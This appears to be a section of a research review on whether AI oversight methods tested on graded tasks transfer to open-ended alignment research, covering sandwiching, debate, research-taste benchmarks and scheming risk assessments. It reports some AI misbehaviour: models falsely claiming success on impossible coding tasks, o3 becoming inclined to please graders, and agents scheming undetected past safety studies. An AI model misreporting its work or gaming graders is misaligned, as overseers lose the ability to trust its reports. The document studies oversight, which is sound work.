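In the two Anthropic projects, the agents made real research decisions. They chose hypotheses, designed training methods and data, and dropped ideas that failed. But people decided what would count as success. Wen and colleagues chose the problem, the pair of models and the metric, and judged which high-scoring methods were illegitimate. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures, read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark, and decided which side effects would disqualify a method. Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents can't use hill-climbing to decide what evidence would settle a question, and neither project required the agents to decide this.

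The projects had different results when people also suggested where to start. Wen and colleagues' agents did much better when each got a different, deliberately vague direction, because otherwise they all settled on a few similar ideas. In Chen and colleagues' project, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 that didn't. But all the agents had read the published literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used one published technique. The result suggests that agents need little extra guidance when people have already published good ideas for solving a problem, but it doesn't show that agents could do without those ideas.

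Wen and colleagues expect the design of evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. Chen and colleagues write in one version of their paper that a fix is tested against an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible human. Another version refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because fallible humans specified them.

Held-out tests refute the simplest form of the charge that the metric replaced the goal, which is that the agents merely fitted the benchmarks they were optimising. A model that resists hidden instructions in scenarios an auditor has newly invented has changed in a way that matters to its users. But the same people usually choose both the metric and the held-out test, with the same idea of the problem in mind. The held-out benchmark for power seeking, for example, used different games from the same collection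 the agents were optimising on. A test would be more demanding if people designed it after the search had ended, without knowing which benchmarks the agents used.

Even that test would cover only failures that researchers can already measure. The deception benchmarks mostly check whether a small model contradicts something it believes when a prompt pressures it to. Alignment researchers also worry about scheming by much more capable models, and these experiments don't show whether the same training would prevent it. Chen and colleagues note that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so the agents have no metric to optimise for them.

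## Whether oversight tested on graded tasks carries over to open-ended research

Where no metric exists, a person or a model has to judge what an agent has done, and nobody can measure directly how well they judge it. The case for relying on such an overseer therefore has to come from tasks with known answers. It has four steps:

1. To test an oversight method, experimenters need work whose quality they know and the overseer does not.
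2. Graded engineering and replication tasks supply such work, in attempts that last hours or days.
3. Whatever makes this work hard to oversee also makes open-ended research hard to oversee.
4. Methods that help overseers on graded tasks should therefore help them on open-ended research.

The argument that oversight tested on graded tasks carries over to open-ended research requires overseers to go wrong for the same reasons in both, though the two kinds of work can differ in other ways.

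### Known answers and simple deference

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in *Confirmation bias* that judging an oversight method by whether it makes overseers more confident, rather than against known answers, would mislead experimenters. They told people that GPT-4, a model from 2023, was correct most of the time but not always, and asked them to judge its answers. In one study, participants researched the answers online, half of them with the model's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

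Experimenters can also misread results when they do know the answers. In the first sandwiching experiment, people who discussed hard questions with a chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, and a model gets 75% right both on those questions and on the rest. If the person defers to the model on the rest, the pair scores 82.5%, even though the person never evaluated the model's answers. The pair's advantage over the model disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

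Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment with 192 people, using questions that few of them could answer unaided. The methods they tested showed no overall advantage, although reading arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong. An oversight experiment therefore needs a baseline in which the overseer approves everything. If 75% of an agent's attempts are sound, that overseer is right 75% of the time.

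Graded research tasks can supply the known answers if someone first checks the high-scoring attempts for hacks. Experimenters must also hide the grader from the overseer, who would otherwise just run it, but this is easy to do. In TasteVal, for example, a program scores every submission on both validation and test data, and the model that designs the experiments sees only the validation score. Experimenters could give an overseer the same information and ask whether the result will hold up on the test data.

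Hiding the grader forces the overseer to work from the code and the report, but the overseer still knows that good work means a low error on new data or a faithful replication of a particular paper. An overseer of open-ended research has to figure out what good work would be.

### Points to check and judgment calls

Much of an overseer's job is the same for graded tasks and open-ended research. In both, the records are long, the code is unfamiliar, and the agent's report may be wrong. Rerunning scripts, looking for test data that has leaked into training, and comparing reported numbers with the logs are useful in either case. Most of the agent-written papers in *Into the Unknown* failed such checks, so an oversight method that only made them more reliable would still be valuable for open-ended research.

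An overseer can't check a choice of research question by rerunning it. They would have to pay a second team to pursue the alternative for several months, then judge which answer was worth more. In the shadow evaluations, researchers graded agents' answers to questions from the researchers' own unpublished papers. One agent tried six approaches and concluded that none could work. An overseer could have confirmed every number in the agent's paper without discovering that this conclusion didn't follow.

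An invented example shows how much the mix matters. Suppose an overseer is right about 90% of the points that can be checked and 60% of the judgment calls. If judgment calls make up a share j of the work, the overseer's overall accuracy is

$$A = 0.9\,(1-j) + 0.6\,j$$

An overseer is right 84% of the time on a graded task where judgment calls make up 20% of the work. The same overseer, working just as carefully, is right 69% of the time on an open-ended project where judgment calls make up 70% of the work.

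Suppose the experimenters compare two assistants for this overseer. One finds bugs and raises the overseer's accuracy on checkable points to 98%. The other raises accuracy on judgment calls to 70%.

| | Graded task (20% judgment calls) | Open-ended project (70% judgment calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 84% | 69% |
| With the assistant that finds bugs | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| With the assistant for judgment calls | 86% | 76% |

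The assistant that finds bugs looks much better on the graded task, but the other assistant is more useful on the open-ended project. Experimenters who chose between them by overall accuracy on graded tasks would pick the wrong one for the open-ended project, even though every measurement was correct.

They could avoid this by scoring the two kinds of points separately, but then they would need an answer key for judgment calls, and the available keys are noisy. Other researchers agree with the answers in TASTE, the benchmark of safety research proposals, an estimated 77% of the time, after Baig and colleagues had removed most of the disputed cases. If a key with two possible answers per question is right with probability g, and its errors are unrelated to the overseer's, an overseer with true accuracy a will match it at a rate of

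$$a\,g + (1-a)(1-g)$$

When g is 0.77, an improvement in true accuracy from 60% to 70% appears as a rise from 55.4% to 60.8%. That 5.4-point rise is about the size of the sampling error on TASTE's 92 pairs, so an experiment with that many pairs could easily miss a method that works.

### Mistakes that reviewers share

If overseers' mistakes on judgment calls were independent, experimenters could compensate by adding overseers. A majority of five people who are each right 60% of the time would be right 68% of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each person's chance of being right on a question to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so adding overseers makes the verdict worse.

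Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, found signs of such a bias. They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two methods for jailbreaking a model, and asked researchers with relevant backgrounds which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Mathematical complexity misled many of them into preferring the more elaborate idea in cases where it had done worse.

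The experts did, however, agree with each other more than they would have by guessing. On average, an expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time, while five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority only about 69% of the time. With 45 pairs, a gap of that size is unlikely to be luck. The opinions the experts shared didn't help them predict the results.

The experts spent only about nine minutes on each judgment, and the pairs came from a subset chosen to be challenging. The experts were also forecasting results, whereas an overseer of finished research can read them. People are therefore probably better at judging a completed project than these figures suggest. But an overseer who has to decide whether an agent was right to drop an idea, or which of its proposals to fund, is in much the same position as the experts.

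Sandwiching doesn't solve this problem. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* describes expert supervision as an approximate upper bound on what non-experts can achieve with help. If the experts share a mistake, it becomes part of the answer key, and a method that led non-experts to the correct answer would lose marks. Replacing people with models may introduce other biases. *rTaste* cites evidence that language models asked whether a research proposal is sound strongly tend to approve it.

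### Why errors in automated alignment research may go unseen

Bowkis and colleagues apply this concern to a plan in which each generation of AI agents does alignment research on the next. The research feeds into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help to assess their successors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. They give five reasons why errors in the agents' research may be harder to find than errors in human research, some of which also go undetected.

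Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to repeat each other's errors. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and the links between results become harder to trace. The solution for a very capable system may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

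Graded tasks can reproduce some of the conditions of overseeing open-ended research. Agents' attempts at these tasks contain real mistakes, which test oversight better than flaws planted by experimenters. Experimenters can also train an agent to win an overseer's approval, then use the hidden score to check whether errors the overseer misses become more common. They can give the overseer far more attempts than anyone could read carefully. Tasks whose solutions people can't follow but whose grades they can still trust are much harder to find, unless a program can verify the answer. Even then, the program doesn't check what the answer implies about a future model.

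Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of current models' errors are relatively easy to catch. They cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples on impossible coding tasks. They also accept that most sciences correct their mistakes over time. In most open-ended research, then, an overseer's misjudgment wastes money and delays progress, but someone will probably discover it.

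The danger is greatest where waiting for a correction is unsafe, such as when testing whether a powerful model would do serious harm. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" and suggests that alignment research may lack tasks whose outcomes provide safe feedback. Overseers of that research would then have less to learn from.

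### Ten papers with one assumption

An overall assessment can be wrong even if every piece of research behind it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. The combined evidence is strong if the papers are independent, but it may be much weaker if they all depend on the same theory of how such agents behave.

With invented numbers, suppose the agent is as likely to be scheming as not before anyone reads the papers. A harmless agent passes all ten studies, while a scheming agent has a one-in-two chance of passing each. If E is the event that the agent passes them all, the probability that it is scheming is

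$$P(\text{scheming} \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid \text{scheming})}{P(E \mid \text{scheming}) + P(E \mid \text{harmless})}$$

If the studies are independent, a scheming agent passes all ten with probability 1/1,024, and the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. If there is instead a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and a scheming agent would pass every study in that case, its chance of passing all ten becomes 0.9/1,024 + 0.1, or about 10%, and the probability of scheming is 9.2%. Ten more studies based on the same theory would lower this only to 9.1%.

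An overseer who checked each paper separately would find nothing wrong, because the mistake is treating the ten results as independent. Some dependencies are hard to spot because they appear only among three or more papers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that reviewers could base the assessment on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them.

Benchmarks like RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench score each attempt separately, so they don't test the skill of combining 20 attempts into one conclusion. Many oversight methods divide a hard question into easier parts, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods have no good way to put the parts back together when their uncertainties are correlated. They propose testing agents on sets of correlated events whose outcomes the experimenters know. Such a test would have a clear answer key, so researchers could fill this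 gap in the existing benchmarks without first working out how to score judgment.

### Why a method worked

The last step of the argument assumes that a method that succeeds on graded tasks will also succeed on open-ended research, which depends on why it succeeded. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the reason behind the success of one popular method, debate. In their version, a strong model proposes a solution and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with having the judge hear only from the proposer. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, all with answers a program can check.

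Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of the five model combinations, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weighs correct and incorrect solutions equally, and made no difference for the other two. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. A single critique worked about as well as a full exchange of arguments.

Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked much less once a critic had joined, treating the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself.

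In programming, a critic can name an input on which the code fails, and the judge can work through it. If a critic objects that an experiment addresses the wrong question, the judge may have nothing comparable to verify and has to weigh one opinion against another, as judges did in the combinations where debate failed. Developers would also struggle to find out in advance whether debate will help, because the test Elasky and colleagues recommend, whether the critic beats the judge, requires known answers. The researchers describe the transfer of their results to fuzzier tasks as a hypothesis, and with only five combinations, they are also cautious about their explanation.

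Debate could still help with judgment calls. A critic might point out an alternative explanation the judge had overlooked. Some disputes about judgment also depend on a fact that someone can look up, including some of the disputes between TASTE's researchers. A method that resolved only disputes of this kind would still be useful.

### Scoring decisions by their outcomes

For some judgment calls, the agent's later work shows which option was better. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, collected 502 such decisions from agents' trajectories, 390 in software engineering and 112 in research tasks from RE-Bench and HCAST. Some come from two attempts at the same task that took different directions, only one of which succeeded. Others come from a single attempt in which the agent dropped a failing approach for one that worked. The model under test sees the record up to the decision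 and chooses between the two directions.

In one case, an agent was looking for the formula behind a table of numbers. It had established that the formula contained 1/X4 and that the remainder was closely related to X3. It then chose to fit a straight line first rather than apply each of the permitted functions to X3. The line was wrong by as much as 0.54, so the agent tried the functions and found that the remainder was the cosine of X3. The answer key counts the straight line as the wrong choice, although a researcher might reasonably defend it as a quick first test.

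Pan and colleagues present each question twice, with the options in both orders, and give credit only if both answers are right, so a model that guesses scores 25%. The best of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. The average depended heavily on how soon the deciding evidence appeared:

| When the better choice becomes clear | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is already in the record | 158 | 62.3% |
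| Hints in the record are enough | 219 | 42.9% |
| After the next observation | 56 | 31.5% |
| After more work | 69 | 21.0% |

In two models tested at several settings, longer reasoning made no clear difference. These questions would suit an oversight experiment because an overseer who reads a trajectory partway through faces the same choice, and the experimenters know what happened next.

However, the outcome of one attempt doesn't always show whether a decision was good. Suppose one direction succeeds in 60% of attempts and another in 40%. If experimenters pair one attempt at each and keep only the pairs in which one succeeded and the other failed, the better direction will be the successful one in only 69% of those pairs (0.36 out of 0.36 + 0.16). Pan and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping a question only if several models all agree with the answer after reading the whole record.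 Two human reviewers who saw the outcomes agreed with the answer key in 170 of 172 clear verdicts. A more direct solution would be to run each direction many times, which an automatic grader makes practical.

The filters also remove the cases that most resemble open-ended research. Only 11% of the candidate decisions passed, and 13 of the 502 needed substantial further work to settle. The near-chance score on late evidence may mean that the models judge badly, or that nobody could have known the answer at the time. In both cases, the answer key exists because each task has a score that eventually settles the question.

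When agents choose their own questions, the outcome needs interpretation. In *rTaste*, agents read a recent paper, propose experiments and state in advance what result would count as success. Four proposals tested the same idea, that a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. Three reviewers judged that all four results supported the idea, so an answer key based on passing and failing would have marked the fourth experiment as a mistake.

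Process supervision, in which an overseer rewards each step of the work, has the same limitation. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the evidence for process supervision comes mainly from mathematics and programming, and notes that open-ended work often lacks reliable labels for individual steps.

### Practising on easier judgments

Overseers may not need an answer key for the hardest decisions if skill learned on easier ones carries over, and there is some evidence that it does. GPT-4.1 predicted which of two research ideas would do better only 51.9% of the time. After Wen, Si and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs, it reached 77% on more recent ones. On a set of 45 pairs, their full system, which also searches the literature, scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of experts scored 48.9%. With so few pairs, that difference could be luck. The full system scored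 63.6% on a small set of unpublished ideas.

Pan and colleagues trained a smaller model on their software engineering decisions, and its score on tasks it had never seen rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. When the model advised an agent on 41 programming tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% without advice to 33.7%, compared with 39.0% when the advice was always correct. Part of this gain may have come simply from the notes given to the agent, which described where earlier runs had gone wrong and listed the options. Still, the model's improvement on new tasks suggests that research judgment can be learned from scores.

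These tests all have answers, so they show that judgment can carry over from one graded task to another. Bowkis and colleagues explain why carrying it over to tasks without answers is harder. Suppose developers train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model may learn to predict a bad measure very well. To find out whether this has happened, the developers would have to judge the experiments it designs, which they couldn't do in the first place.

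Researchers can still measure how quickly overseers' accuracy falls as decisions take longer to settle. They can train overseers on decisions that are settled at once, then test them on decisions settled a day later and a month later. A steady decline would allow a cautious forecast for decisions that nobody can score, while a sudden drop would be a warning. Accuracy declines steadily towards chance in Pan and colleagues' results, but these come from models without special training and cover only decisions within a single attempt.

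### Starting with empirical research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes two ways of evaluating work. *Output-focused evaluation* examines the work itself, as when a physicist reads a string theory textbook to see whether its claims are right. *Process-focused evaluation* examines where the work came from, including the authors' reputation and the quality of the peer review. Most evaluation combines the two, and people rely more on the process when the output is hard to judge.

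Graded tasks test whether an overseer can recognise good output, and they show how an agent behaves when someone can check its work. The evidence about behaviour is useful only if the agent behaves similarly when nobody can check. The experiments with successive versions of o3 give reason to doubt that it will, because training on scored tasks made the model more inclined to do whatever it believed the grader wanted. Such an agent may work carefully when a program grades it but settle for persuading a human grader.

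Carlsmith also divides research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they only need to see whether a number went up. In "normal science", such as biology, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Further experiments or mathematics help settle disagreements. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or the analysis of risks that nobody can test yet, they can only think and argue. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker record with conceptual research.

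He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, and he proposes automating that part first and using the agents to improve evaluation for the rest. The agents could run many oversight experiments, including some on conceptual work. For example, experimenters could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether an oversight method helps people find them. They could withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training data, then ask physicists from other specialties to recover those results with the model's help. They could also build simulated societies, ask for forecasts, and run the simulations to check the forecasts.

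The shadow evaluations offer some support for this plan. The experts gave specific reasons for rejecting the agents' papers, so people could evaluate this kind of open-ended empirical work without a metric, although these experts had already spent months on the same questions. The plan also fits how AI companies appear to work today. *rTaste* cites a risk assessment of four leading developers in which METR saw no sign that any of them let agents set research priorities or budgets. As long as people choose the questions, overseers don't have to judge whether agents choose them well.

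Bowkis and colleagues would object that empirical work already contains conceptual judgments. Someone has to decide whether an experiment on a small model is relevant to a larger one, and any mistake in that decision will carry over into an oversight method developed through many such experiments. Carlsmith agrees that a safety case is partly conceptual, because it must combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of this work themselves to reach agents that match the best human alignment researchers. Bowkis and colleagues think every generation of agents will need another such assessment, with more evidence to combine and arguments that are harder to follow.

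Experiments could narrow this disagreement. Experimenters could take research projects newer than an agent's training data, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest, and mark which points in each project an overseer can check and which are judgment calls that later work has settled. They could then try a range of oversight methods and measure how much each one improves checking and how much it improves judgment. If the methods that help most with checking also help most with judgment, tests on graded tasks would be a good way to choose methods for open-ended research. If the two gains are unrelated, even a large improvement on RE-Bench or PaperBench would be little evidence that an overseer can recognise a badly chosen question.
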